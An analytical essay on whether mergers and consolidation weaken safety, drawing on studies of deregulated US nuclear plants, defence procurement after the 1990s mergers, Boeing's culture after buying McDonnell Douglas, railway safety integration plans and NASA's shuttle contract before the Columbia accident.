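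The improvement is now in some doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller and less significant effect on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved or stayed much the same, but neither found that it got worse. Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns only initiating events, so it doesn't directly affect the findings on fires or radiation.

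Changes in reporting could distort some of these figures. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how much care they took. An emergency shutdown is hard to hide because the plant stops producing electricity, but a small fire is easier to leave out of a report.

Very little of the improvement in output seems to have come from consolidation itself. In a preliminary draft from 2011, Davis and Wolfram tried to separate the effects of consolidation and deregulation, using the fact that some reactors joined larger fleets while remaining regulated. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with a gain of about half a percentage point in output, a small part of the total. Fleets had an advantage in refuelling, which a reactor needs about every eighteen months. A company with one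 reactor may hire temporary workers for the job, while a company with several can keep a permanent crew and spread the best methods between plants. The draft also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after the changes. That drop could have been chance, but the data ruled out an increase of more than 5 per cent.

Hausman gives several reasons to be careful about generalizing from the safety results. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so Hausman assumes that it moves in the same direction as the risk of smaller events. Owners' liability for a catastrophe is limited, so they have too little reason to prevent one. The new owners had a strong reason to avoid faults only because the regulator could shut down an unsafe plant. The owner of a plant close to retirement might also skip repairs, because few future profits are at stake.

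A wider study of deregulation, covering American airlines and railways and British nuclear power, found no widespread safety lapses either, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Together, these findings are decent evidence that owners who pursue profit need not become careless. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of losing rivals, because the reactors' new owners had moved into a competitive market, and their regulator could close one plant while about a hundred others kept running. A government with only one submarine maker has no other supplier to rely on if it shuts that one down.

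### What the defence mergers did to contracts

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) is the largest statistical study of the defence mergers. It measures competition, contract types and costs, but not safety. It is still useful here because contracts help determine what a supplier loses when it fails.

Carril and Duggan studied four big mergers, including Lockheed's with Martin Marietta and Boeing's with McDonnell Douglas. They sorted 4.3 million contract records from 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles and ships. Each merger affected some markets far more than others. Before they merged, Lockheed had about 22 per cent of the guided-missile market and Martin Marietta about 5 per cent, so the merger removed a real competitor. In guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 21 per cent and Lockheed almost nothing, so the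 merger changed very little. If contracts changed mainly in markets where the merging firms had competed, the mergers were probably responsible.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share, which equals 1 for a monopoly. When two firms with 10 per cent each combine, the index rises by 0.02:

0.20² − (0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02

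Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger of that size increased the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. They also estimate that it moved about 5 per cent of spending from fixed-price contracts, where the supplier bears any overrun, to cost-plus contracts, where the government repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. The second estimate is less certain, and it weakened when they let goods, services and research follow separate trends.

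Carril and Duggan checked whether companies had simply merged in markets where competition was already fading. They looked at the markets that Lockheed Martin's blocked purchase of Northrop Grumman would have concentrated, and found no similar rise in contracts awarded without competition. This makes it more likely that the completed mergers caused the rise, although the check covers only about three years after the deal collapsed.

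Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in what the Pentagon paid, and major weapons programmes run by merged contractors did not become noticeably more expensive than others. They infer that the government's power as the main buyer kept prices down. Contract changes and cancellations fell in the markets that became more concentrated. This might mean that work was going more smoothly, or that officials with no alternative supplier had stopped pressing for corrections.

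Awarding more contracts without competition should lower B, since a supplier that fails is more likely to get the next contract anyway. The effect of cost-plus contracts is less clear. They reduce what the supplier spends on care, because the government pays for tests, but the government often pays to fix failures too. If a contract covered half of each, k and B would both halve and the chosen risk would stay the same. The supplier would become more careful only if the contract covered a larger share of testing costs than of repair costs.

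### People who do not pay for the accident

In the model, a firm is a single owner who knows the odds and bears the whole of B. In a real company, the person who decides whether to run a test rarely bears the consequences of the accident it would have prevented. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, a manager who runs a programme for five years has about a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident in that time. Doubling the risk raises that chance to about 1 per cent. Even then, the manager will almost certainly have moved on before an accident happens, but a late delivery may reduce this year's bonus.

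People also misjudge the odds. Suppose a firm believes its technology is ten times safer than it is. It will take enough care to reach what it thinks is a risk of 0.1 per cent, but the true risk will be 1 per cent. Vaughan found that NASA drifted into this kind of mistake before the Challenger accident.

A merger can affect both problems without changing k or B for the firm as a whole. New owners may reward managers for different things, and the people who would have challenged a bad estimate may retire or lose their jobs. With fewer employers, an engineer who objects to a decision will also find it harder to get similar work elsewhere. Hirschman's argument suggests that some engineers will speak up more because they can't easily leave, but others will keep quiet to protect their jobs.

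## What the merger with McDonnell Douglas changed inside Boeing

Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997 left an unusually detailed record of what happens when new executives change what a firm rewards, because four American academics were already studying Boeing's workers and kept surveying them until 2006. Their surveys support part of the common account that the merger ruined a great engineering company and led to the two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The academics also recorded a recovery that this account usually leaves out.

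### New bosses and new targets

Boeing was the buyer, and its chief executive, Phil Condit, kept his job. Condit was an engineer who had led development of the 777 airliner. His new deputy, Harry Stonecipher, had run McDonnell Douglas and quadrupled its share price, partly by cutting costs. Stonecipher and John McDonnell, a member of the founding family, became the merged company's largest shareholders, as the sociologist Leon Grunberg recounts in WBUR's *For Boeing, A New CEO*.

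*Boeing VS. Boeing* (Useem, 2000), a long Fortune report, mentions "several" McDonnell Douglas executives in surprisingly powerful positions after the merger. Boeing veterans still held the top job and ran the airliner division. According to *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (Northwest Labor Press, 2011), most top executives and directors seemed to have come from McDonnell Douglas, but this is probably an exaggeration.

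Stonecipher owed much of his influence to a crisis Boeing had brought on itself. Ron Woodard, who ran the airliner division, had cut prices to try to win two-thirds of the market. He then tried to double production while the factories were changing their computer systems. In October 1997 Boeing had to stop its 737 and 747 lines for 25 days. It lost $178 million that year, its first loss in half a century, although a much larger write-down on McDonnell Douglas's old airliner factories also contributed. In August 1998 Stonecipher warned the division's managers to improve, saw no response and told Condit it was time to act. Condit removed Woodard and several other senior Boeing people. Woodard's replacement, Alan Mulally, also came from Boeing.

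Finance staff then gained an authority they had never had at Boeing, where even production managers had been unable to see what their aircraft cost. Debby Hopkins, a new finance chief from General Motors, drew up charts showing which programmes created or destroyed value for shareholders. When she left in 2000, Mike Sears of McDonnell Douglas replaced her, though he had no direct experience in finance. Boeing also sent managers to practise running a business at a training centre near St Louis that McDonnell Douglas had planned before the merger.

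*Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010) reports that Stonecipher promised Boeing would never again sell aircraft at no profit and set a goal of double-digit profit margins. The airliner division's operating margin rose from 4.2 per cent in 1999 to 8.9 per cent in 2000. In a 1998 speech, Stonecipher told employees to "quit behaving like a family and become more like a team". In 2004, as chief executive, he said he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that it was still a great engineering firm, but that people invested in it to make money.

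In the model of a firm's choice of care, a profit target like this raises k, the cost of care, for the manager who has to meet it, because executives are watching profit and every extra test reduces it. But Mulally's weekly review of the airliner division, which ran from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., covered defects as well as costs and overtime, so senior managers may have seen some quality problems sooner than their predecessors would have.

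### The strike and the move to Chicago

In February 2000 Boeing's engineers and technicians went on strike for 40 days and delayed at least 50 aircraft. It was the first major strike in the 56-year history of their union, SPEEA, which Useem compares to a professional debating society. The strikers wanted better benefits but also a say in decisions. In KNKX's *Did the Boeing engineers' strike of 2000 succeed in the long run?*, the union negotiator Stan Sorscher recalls that they felt managers were turning down good ideas to save money.

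The union won everything it had asked for in the contract, but the atmosphere at work got worse. Strikers resented colleagues who had crossed the picket line, managers felt betrayed, and experienced people resigned. Boeing assigned a manager named Hank Queen to repair relations, and he had supervisors ask each employee what mattered most to them and why. Teams also chose processes to improve. Contract talks in 2002, 2005 and 2008 went much more smoothly.

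In Hirschman's terms, the engineers had used their voice. Boeing listened to them about how they did their daily work, but they had much less influence over what the company built and who built it.

In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from its main airliner factories. The company said it wanted a head office separate from any one of its businesses, since the mergers had given it large operations in several states. Critics treat the move as proof that executives no longer wanted to hear from engineers. It probably made informal conversations between the two groups rarer, but there is little direct evidence of how it affected engineering decisions. Employees' attitudes improved over the next few years while the headquarters stayed in Chicago, so distance alone can't explain their unhappiness.

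### Outsourcing the 787

Boeing had always bought some parts, such as engines, from other companies. For the 787 Dreamliner, which it began in 2003, it also handed much of the design to suppliers and asked them to share the cost and risk. Hurt (2010), in a review of the book *Turbulence*, reports that the parts came from 135 sites in two dozen countries. Workers at Boeing's factory in Everett, near Seattle, were then supposed to snap the sections together. Many of the sections that arrived in 2008 and 2009 did not fit.

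The aircraft was more than three years late. KNKX's *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company* (2015) reports that Boeing had $28 billion in deferred production costs on the programme by 2015. Boeing incurred these costs building the early aircraft, but its accounts spread them over later ones. Hurt wrote in 2010 that outsourcing had largely achieved its aims of cutting costs and opening foreign markets, but the claim about costs has not held up.

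Grunberg compares the 787 with the 777, which Boeing developed before the merger, taking about five years and spending about $5 billion. On the 777, engineers and production workers sat together, and Mulally gathered all 10,000 people on the programme three or four times a year. Grunberg says that on the 787, Boeing lost "configuration control" of its supply chain. Configuration control means keeping an exact record of which version of every part goes into each aircraft. Cynthia Cole, a retired Boeing engineer, recalls that the records on her military programmes identified every part by its serial number. If a part turns out to be faulty, a manufacturer needs such records to find the other aircraft that contain it.

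The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Greenberg and colleagues themselves suggest that the 787's complexity may have been its fatal flaw. A more complicated aircraft would probably have been late even if Boeing had designed all of it. Cole was on the picket line in 2000 and later led the union, so she is not a neutral witness.

Many employees who answered the academics' surveys feared that Boeing would lose engineering knowledge through outsourcing. They had a personal interest in keeping the work, but the delays suggest that they were at least partly right. Greenberg and colleagues say that some employees warned early that Boeing was outsourcing too much of the aircraft, and that the company's culture silenced them.

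People often attribute the outsourcing to McDonnell Douglas's influence, and it fits Stonecipher's wish to earn more from less investment. But one angry employee whom Greenberg and colleagues quote blamed Condit and Mulally as well as Stonecipher. Condit and Mulally were Boeing engineers who had led the development of the 777, the programme that critics hold up as the model of the old Boeing.

### Four surveys in ten years

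The survey team consisted of Edward Greenberg, a political scientist, Grunberg, the psychologist Sarah Moore and the market researcher Patricia Sikora. They sent questionnaires to about 5,000 people picked at random from more than 80,000 Boeing workers around Seattle. They also held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups. Cascade PBS's *Survivor's guilt at Boeing* (2009) gives a figure of 3,500 employees, which may be the number who initially replied.

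Hurt dates the four surveys to 1997, 2000, 2003 and 2006, while Northwest Labor Press dates the first to 1996. Moore's *Vita* (2009) lists a report to Boeing on employees' attitudes from October 1997, two months after the merger closed. The first survey therefore probably measured attitudes before the new management had changed much.

The study centers on 525 people who stayed at Boeing throughout and answered all four surveys. Because these were the same people each time, changes in their average answers can't be due to employees joining or leaving. Attitudes to the company generally worsened from the first survey to the third. Greenberg and colleagues describe a sharp drop in satisfaction and commitment and a surge in stress.

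In Boeing's own polling, the share of employees who rated the company favourably as a place to work compared with other firms fell from 61 per cent in 1998 to 39 per cent in 2000.

By 2006 the mood had improved a lot. Grunberg reports that trust, commitment, engagement and identification with the company had all risen. Boeing was receiving many orders for the 787, and one engineer told the researchers that the decision to build it was the most important change at the company in ten years. *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008) reports that most attitudes to the job and the company had returned to their levels in the first survey. Many measures of health and family life showed lasting effects, though some were positive.

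This result is much milder than the team's later work suggests. *Rough Landings* describes a "culture of fear, distrust and silence" that began around the time of the merger and was still damaging Boeing in 2010. Both accounts could be true, because the 787's worst delays came after the last survey and may have undone the recovery. But Moore said in 2011 that the team had interviewed only a few people since 2006, so there is much less evidence for the second decline than for the first.

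The team also followed people who left, and found that those who stayed went on to have more depression and higher blood pressure, even after adjusting for age and earlier health. According to the University of Puget Sound, where Grunberg and Moore worked, people who were laid off were often happier than those who kept their jobs. Some managers who carried out the layoffs felt emotionally numb or stressed for up to three years.

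*Repeated Downsizing Contact* (Moore, Grunberg and Greenberg, 2004) studied 1,244 workers at a large, unnamed manufacturer. Workers who had experienced more rounds of layoffs, either directly or through people around them, felt less secure and less clear about what their jobs involved. They were also more depressed and more likely to want to leave. If the same was true at Boeing, layoffs could have lowered morale without McDonnell Douglas changing the company's culture.

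### The newcomers

Grunberg and Moore interviewed 85 employees for their second book on Boeing, *Emerging from Turbulence* (2015), and published the accounts of 36, including retired staff, long-serving workers and people who had joined within the previous five years. Retired and long-serving workers spoke fondly of the old Boeing, and many were bitter about the 787. New employees almost always rated the culture more highly. One 27-year-old mechanic said that profit was the company's main goal and added, "I don't think there is anything wrong with that."

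University of Puget Sound's *Boeing's 100th anniversary this year is marked by a new book* also gives figures for newly hired workers of different ages. The youngest group, born in 1982 or later, said they worked to their full potential for 66 per cent of the day, while older recruits said 75 per cent or more. About 71 per cent of the youngest agreed that they missed work only when necessary, compared with 80 to 86 per cent of the others. These gaps are probably due more to age than to Boeing, since both groups had joined the same company.

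The newcomers may have been right that Boeing was a decent place to work, but their arrival makes later surveys hard to interpret. In a hypothetical survey, veterans rate the company 4 out of 10 and newcomers rate it 7. If the newcomers' share of the workforce rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the average rises from 4.6 to 5.5, although nobody has changed their mind and the company has not improved. Newcomers also cannot notice the loss of an engineering practice they never saw. This resembles the drift Vaughan found at NASA, except that the standard can slip because the people who remember it retire.

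### What the surveys leave open

The academics measured how people felt about their work but did not count defects, failed inspections or accidents. Engineers' morale may be a poor guide to how well they check their work. Studies of nuclear plants have found a moderate link between staff attitudes and safety performance, but those researchers asked staff about safety directly.

Morale is most closely linked to safety through employees' willingness to report problems. *Rough Landings* gives no before-and-after score for this willingness, but a statement from Boeing lends some support to the claim that employees kept quiet. The company told The Seattle Times that it was hiring consultants to end a climate in which employees were sometimes reluctant to speak up or ask for help. Greenberg and colleagues suspected that these were the same consultants Boeing had used after the merger.

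The problem has lasted. In a staff survey whose results Boeing shared in 2025, the company lagged behind other manufacturers on whether employees felt able to raise concerns without being punished, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. Another trade publication, Airways, reports that 67 per cent were proud to work there, but only 42 per cent had confidence in senior leaders. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that pride improved in the next survey, and the company plans to run one every year. These results are weak evidence of the merger's effects, because by 2025 the company had also been through the 737 MAX crashes and a change of leadership.

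The study also covered only the airliner division around Seattle. A matching survey of McDonnell Douglas's fighter factory in St Louis would have been useful, because workers there faced layoffs at the same company but kept executives they knew. If their morale had fallen just as far, the layoffs would be a more likely cause of the drop in Seattle than the clash of cultures.

### Did McDonnell Douglas ruin Boeing?

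The popular account is strongest on motive, because Stonecipher openly said he had set out to change the culture. One man Grunberg interviewed recalled that the McDonnell Douglas executives were mainly finance people who "cut through the Boeing people like a knife through butter". But many of the changes employees disliked started before the merger or had other causes.

| Change | When it began | Link to McDonnell Douglas |
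|---|---|---|
| Study of Toyota's production methods | 1993 | None |
| Replacement of factory computer systems | 1994 | None |
| Double-digit profit target | 1997–98 | Strong: Stonecipher set it |
| Removal of senior Boeing managers | 1998 | Strong: Stonecipher pressed for it |
| Move to Chicago | 2001 | Moderate: the mergers had spread the company across the country |
| Mass layoffs after the merger | 1998, with a second wave from 2001 | Moderate: the new managers wanted lower costs, but the second wave followed the collapse in air travel after September 11 |
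| Outsourcing of 787 design | 2003 | Moderate: it suited Stonecipher's aims, but Boeing veterans shared the decision |
| Heaviest share buybacks | 2013 | Weak: other large US companies were doing the same |

Pressure from shareholders was growing throughout American industry. McMillan's *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline* reports that from 1997, US companies spent more on buying back their own shares than on dividends. A buyback returns cash to shareholders and tends to raise the price of the remaining shares. Boeing has spent more than $43 billion on buybacks since 2009, and from 2013 to 2018 they took almost 80 per cent of its free cash. Stonecipher had left long before then, though his changes may have made later executives more willing to spend money this way. But buybacks were so common at other companies that Boeing would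 probably have made them without the merger.

Competition from Airbus also pushed Boeing to cut costs. Deregulation had made American airlines more careful about what they paid for aircraft, and in 1999 Airbus sold more aircraft than Boeing for the first time. This supports ITIF's reply to Khan, since Boeing's managers faced more competitive pressure after the merger than before it.

The timing of the surveys fits the layoffs particularly well. Large job cuts began in 1998, and by October 2000, Useem reported, Boeing's workforce had shrunk from 230,000 to 185,000. AviationPros' *Boeing Steadily Rehiring Laid-Off Workers* (2006) reports that after the September 11 attacks, Boeing cut its workforce in Washington state by more than 27,000, to a low of 52,763 in June 2004, before it began hiring again. Morale was low in 2003, during the cuts, and had recovered by 2006, during the hiring. The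 influence of the McDonnell Douglas executives explains this recovery less easily, since one of them, Stonecipher, was chief executive for part of that period.

Grunberg, too, thinks that layoffs hurt morale more than the new production methods did. Boeing had always cut jobs when orders fell, and workers accepted this as part of the business. After the merger, they were upset because they felt that managers now cut jobs as a strategy, even when the company was doing well. Some told the researchers, "If I'm just a number to them, then they're just a paycheck to me." This puts part of the blame back on the new management, but we can't tell from the surveys how much.

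### What was wrong with the old Boeing

Greenberg and colleagues do not admire Stonecipher, but they accept that Boeing had become "a somewhat bloated, plodding firm" that needed to change quickly. Cascade PBS's *The burden of the 787* (2011) recalls that a former chief executive, asked how many people worked at Boeing, answered "About half of them." Before the merger, Boeing also had bribery scandals and a culture that favoured well-connected men.

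Some of Boeing's methods hurt both quality and profits. It tracked the four million parts of an airliner with a manual numbering system from the Second World War, and changing one part of a 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages of drawings. About 30 per cent of drawings had a wrong part number. Workers trimmed panels that did not fit and filled gaps with thin pieces of metal.

By 2000 a laser-guided process on the 747 had made these adjustments unnecessary. The labour needed to build a new 737 fell from as many as 30,000 hours to 6,500. In 1999 three shifts of workers took 22 days to assemble the aircraft, and by 2005 two shifts took 11 days, which cut the total number of shifts worked by two-thirds. Fewer wrong part numbers and improvised repairs mean fewer opportunities for error, although faster work isn't always safer. Blaming the merger for everything that went wrong at Boeing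 overlooks improvements like these, although Boeing had started on many of them before the merger.

### Boeing without the merger

No similar American company stayed independent, so Boeing has no close comparison. Airbus had different owners and went through a merger of its own. We can only ask which changes at Boeing would probably have happened without the merger.

Without the merger, Boeing would still have faced Airbus, impatient investors and its own production crisis, and would almost certainly have kept adopting Toyota's methods. It might even have cut more jobs after 2001, because without McDonnell Douglas's military contracts it would have depended more on airlines. Condit told Useem that he could not have changed the company "without someone like Harry", so he might have hired a cost-cutter from outside anyway.

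The merger determined who led Boeing's turn towards profit and gave him allies, a large shareholding and a training centre. Without the merger, that turn would probably have been slower, and engineers might have had more influence over it. The 787 is the hardest case to judge. Boeing would have wanted partners to share the cost of a new aircraft anyway, but managers who cared less about return on investment might have kept the wings and more of the design in-house.

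The evidence therefore suggests that the merger sped up a change that was already coming and weakened the people most likely to object to its risks, which is a narrower claim than the popular one. The surveys can't show whether this made Boeing's aircraft less safe. The McDonnell Douglas executives' focus on money doesn't prove they were careless, as the sales of American nuclear plants suggest.

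### Safety plans for railway mergers

US railway regulators have tried to make merging companies deal with clashing habits in advance. In 1996 Union Pacific bought Southern Pacific, another large railway in the western United States. The next year its network became badly congested, and several people died in a series of train collisions. When two other railways applied soon after to divide up a third, Conrail, regulators required them to submit safety integration plans. In 2002 a federal rule, 49 CFR part 244, made such plans standard for mergers between the largest railways.

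A plan must cover training, operating rules, equipment, signals, track and bridges, hazardous materials, dispatching, level crossings, staffing, investment and computer systems. For each, the companies must describe how their practices differ and how they will combine them, with a timetable and the staff and money they will commit.

The rule also requires merging railways to plan how they will combine their corporate cultures. They must identify the differences, explain how these lead to different practices on the railway, and set out step by step how they will arrive at the best practices. The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, reviews the plan. The Surface Transportation Board, which decides whether the merger can go ahead, considers the plan during its environmental review. If the board approves the merger, the railway must follow the plan until it finishes combining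 its operations.

The rule now applies to Union Pacific's proposed merger with Norfolk Southern, which would create the first coast-to-coast railway in the United States. The board set a timetable for the case on 18 August 2026 and later refused opponents' requests to dismiss it without a review, according to Union Pacific (2026). It has also begun its environmental review, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB begins environmental review of UP-NS merger*, during which officials and the public can examine how the two railways plan to combine safely. The companies have also signed a "Jobs-for-Life" agreement with one union, SMART-MD. Boeing's experience suggests such a promise could protect morale, but dispatchers who must learn another railway's rules will still need training and time.

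Neither American nor European officials asked Boeing for anything like this in 1997. If they had required a similar plan, the two companies would have had to write down how their engineers and accountants shared power, and which company's habits would prevail. The plan would have been of limited use, because executives who want to change a culture are unlikely to describe the change as a hazard. It would also probably have expired before Boeing outsourced the 787, six years after the merger. To catch a change that slow, a regulator would have to survey the same workers for a decade, as the four academics did, and also count defects.

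## What happened when governments cut their own engineering checks

The changes at Boeing took place inside the company, but a government that consolidates its suppliers may also cut its own engineers who check their work, as the Pentagon did in the 1990s. A single large contractor can manage how the parts of a project fit together, so the government seems to need fewer people to coordinate and inspect the work.

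A second check is valuable because it repeats work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contractor's inspectors miss 10 per cent of faults and the government's inspectors also miss 10 per cent. If the two teams make unrelated mistakes, 1 per cent of faults get past both, and removing the government team raises that to 10 per cent. But teams that share a mistaken belief tend to miss the same faults. If the government's inspectors catch only half of what the contractor missed, 5 per cent of faults get through, and the second team is worth much less than its 10 per cent miss rate suggests.

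### One operator for the space shuttle

In the mid-1990s NASA managed 86 contracts with 56 firms to operate the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted the agency's engineers to leave routine launches to industry and work on the space station and, eventually, a journey to Mars. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that Goldin followed the management thinker W. Edwards Deming, who held that checks and balances in an organisation were unnecessary and that people should answer for the quality of their own work. In early 1995 the shuttle was also projected to cost $2.5 billion more over the next five years than the White House was likely to approve.

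In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, advised NASA to "consolidate operations under a single-business entity". The Kraft report had a reasonable case, since it found responsibility spread across so many contractors that lines of communication had become unclear. But it also advised NASA to oversee the work much less closely and to cut its safety and quality staff, "without reducing safety". It justified these cuts by calling the shuttle "a mature and reliable system", although the shuttle had flown fewer than 70 times. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later rejected that description, because the shuttle was still an experimental vehicle that produced unexpected faults on every mission.

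NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reviews the agency's work from outside, objected within two months. It wrote that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The panel also thought Kraft's committee was callous to dismiss people with honest doubts as partners in a "safety shield" conspiracy.

José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, where NASA prepared and launched the shuttle, wrote to President Clinton that August. He explained that Kennedy had always used two engineering teams, one from the government and one from the contractor, "to cross check each other and prevent catastrophic errors". Garcia admitted that this was expensive, but said it was the main reason the shuttle had done better than other launch vehicles.

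Garcia worked for the government and had a stake in keeping government jobs, but the panel had no such interest. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, however, had found that NASA achieved its early cuts mainly through greater efficiency, with little effect on the content of the programme. NASA's own study then concluded that the agency could cut another 5,900 people, just under 13 per cent of the workforce, without compromising safety.

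### How NASA paid United Space Alliance

The two main operations contractors, Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, formed United Space Alliance, and each owned half of it. In November 1995 NASA awarded it the contract without a competition. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), an appendix whose conclusions are not necessarily the full board's, adds that four firms had expressed interest. NASA's selection officials decided that only United Space Alliance had the experience to keep the risks to safety and schedule low. Its owners already held 69 per cent of the shuttle-related contracts. Boeing, which had also expressed interest, obtained half of the business anyway when it bought Rockwell's aerospace group in December 1996.

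NASA had previously used cost-plus contracts for this work, and the new one added rewards for performance and for saving money. If United Space Alliance spent less than the target, it kept 35 per cent of the saving and NASA kept the other 65 per cent. Under a pure cost-plus contract, an extra $1 of inspection costs the company nothing, but under the new contract it cost 35 cents in lost bonus. In the model of a firm's choice of care, this raises k, the cost of care.

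NASA recognised the danger and set safety "gates", minimum standards that the company had to meet before it could earn any performance fee. The award fee, the largest pool of money, had a separate gate. NASA officials marked the company out of 100 every six months, and it received nothing if it scored below 61. Operational safety and quality each carried 20 per cent of the marks, the use of small businesses 15 per cent and keeping to the schedule 5 per cent. A company with no marks for operational safety could therefore still score 80. NASA alone decided the fee, so it would have been very unlikely to pay in such an extreme case, but the averaging did hide real failures.

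Between April and September 2000, for example, the official responsible for vehicle engineering gave the company 60, a failing mark. Its managers had supervised an overhaul of Columbia poorly, and inspectors had missed corrosion. Vehicle engineering counted for 22 per cent of the total, and the other areas averaged about 84:

0.22 × 60 + 0.78 × 84.4 ≈ 79

The company received more than $21 million. When each type of work had its own contract, a score of 60 would have cost the vehicle engineers' employer its whole award fee for the period. Consolidation therefore weakened the penalty for bad work in one area, even though the cutoff looked strict.

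NASA penalized United Space Alliance about $2.9 million on each of three flights in 1999 and 2000 because workers had damaged wiring. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board appendix says the contract might have given the company conflicting priorities, but that it was extremely difficult to show that the contract's structure had caused anything.

Supporters had expected savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s, but one estimate puts the total for the first six years at just over $1 billion, or about $170 million a year. Savings fell short partly because NASA never finished the consolidation. It had planned to add the contracts for the main engines and the external fuel tank, but Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed them, successfully resisted.

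### Fewer people to check the work

The government's side of the programme shrank faster than the contractors' side. The staffing figures below come from the main report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). The inspection figures come from its appendix and from a later chapter of the main report on problems that did not cause the accident.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
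| Shuttle staff at NASA headquarters | 120 (1993) | 12 (2003) | −90% |
| Shuttle civil servants at Kennedy | 1,373 (1993) | 615 (2002) | −55% |
| All shuttle civil servants | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) | −55% |
| All shuttle contractor staff | 26,310 (1993) | 15,744 (2002) | −40% |
| Government inspections at Kennedy | 44,000 (1989) | about 8,500 (2003) | −81% |
| Contractor inspections at Kennedy | 300,000 (1989) | about 140,000 (2003) | −53% |
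| Government inspections at Marshall | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 (2002) | −72% |
| Contractor inspections at Marshall | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 (2002) | −44% |

As in the workforce as a whole, many of the civil service cuts came before NASA signed the contract in October 1996. The headquarters staff had already fallen from 120 to 32, partly because Goldin moved management of the shuttle back to Johnson Space Center in Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme from headquarters, resigned because the move restored the arrangement NASA had used before the Challenger accident. The contract then gave NASA a reason to think it could manage with the smaller staff.

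The contract did change the duties of the remaining staff. NASA replaced "oversight", in which its own people examined the work, with "insight", in which they relied more on reviews and statistics. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over managing contractors. The weakness of insight is that officials who rely on a contractor's records learn mainly about the faults the contractor has found.

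Even the inspections that NASA kept produced little information. Between October 2000 and March 2003, government inspectors at Kennedy formally rejected work only 20 times in 141,127 inspections, or about once in 7,000. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this rate statistically improbable. Managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead, and nobody recorded those repairs. Workers found shuttle parts marked "ground test only" that had already flown. Inspectors spent two years asking to add a final check of the main engines, but managers said there were too few staff.

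The cuts had some justification. Engineers had reviewed the critical tasks before reducing the number of inspections, and someone still inspected every task in the most dangerous categories. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board appendix, some inspectors had used formal rejections as a "hammer" against the contractor, which may have led workers to hide mistakes. A few well-chosen inspections can be worth more than thousands of routine ones. But when Kennedy stopped recording most of the faults its inspectors found, NASA lost figures it could have used to judge whether the new system was working.

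For a while the change appeared safe. The safety panel reviewed the contract in November 1996 and found no unacceptable new risks. Then, five seconds after Columbia lifted off in July 1999, a short circuit in a damaged wire cut power to two of its six engine-control computers. An independent team that NASA set up after this and other close calls reported that the desire to save money was weakening risk management, and that NASA's safety staff were not independent enough. Roy Bridges, the director of Kennedy, had threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts there. In 2000 NASA stopped the cuts and announced that it would hire several hundred people.

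### What investigators concluded about Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external tank and hit the left wing. The impact breached the wing's heat protection, and during re-entry on 1 February hot gas entered the wing and melted its structure.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It found no evidence that putting some of the contracts under one firm had "by itself introduced additional technical risk". But it found that the transfer of responsibilities had created barriers to communication, eroded NASA's engineering skills and made an already poor safety system weaker and more complicated. In a later chapter, it said the inspection problems at Kennedy were unrelated to the accident.

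Several facts support the board's caution. The external tank was one of the items Marshall had kept out of the new contract. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* records no sign of negligence in how workers applied the foam. It also records that nobody could reliably test the installed foam without damaging it, so more inspectors would probably not have found the flaw.

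The habit of accepting foam strikes was also much older than United Space Alliance. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the missions with usable pictures, and the same part of the tank had lost a large amount on the seventh shuttle flight, in 1983. NASA had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. This drift, which Vaughan also described in the case of Challenger's O-rings, began while the government still had its full engineering staff.

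NASA's own managers made the worst decisions during the flight. On the second day, engineers reviewing film of the launch asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken. The team of NASA and contractor engineers formed to assess the damage, co-led by NASA and United Space Alliance, also wanted pictures. A United Space Alliance manager telephoned NASA to ask how to get them. NASA's managers declined to request any. They required the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, when they should have required proof that the shuttle was safe. An earlier commission had criticised NASA for making the same demand of a contractor before Challenger's last launch.

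People at the contractor were therefore among those pressing for better evidence, but others there shared the managers' confidence. On the second day, before anyone had analysed the strike, a United Space Alliance manager wrote that the debris did not look big enough to pose a serious threat. Having two teams of engineers was of limited use because so many people in both organisations already believed that foam was harmless. Garcia's cross-checks would have been better at catching a badly fitted part than a mistake that nearly everyone was making.

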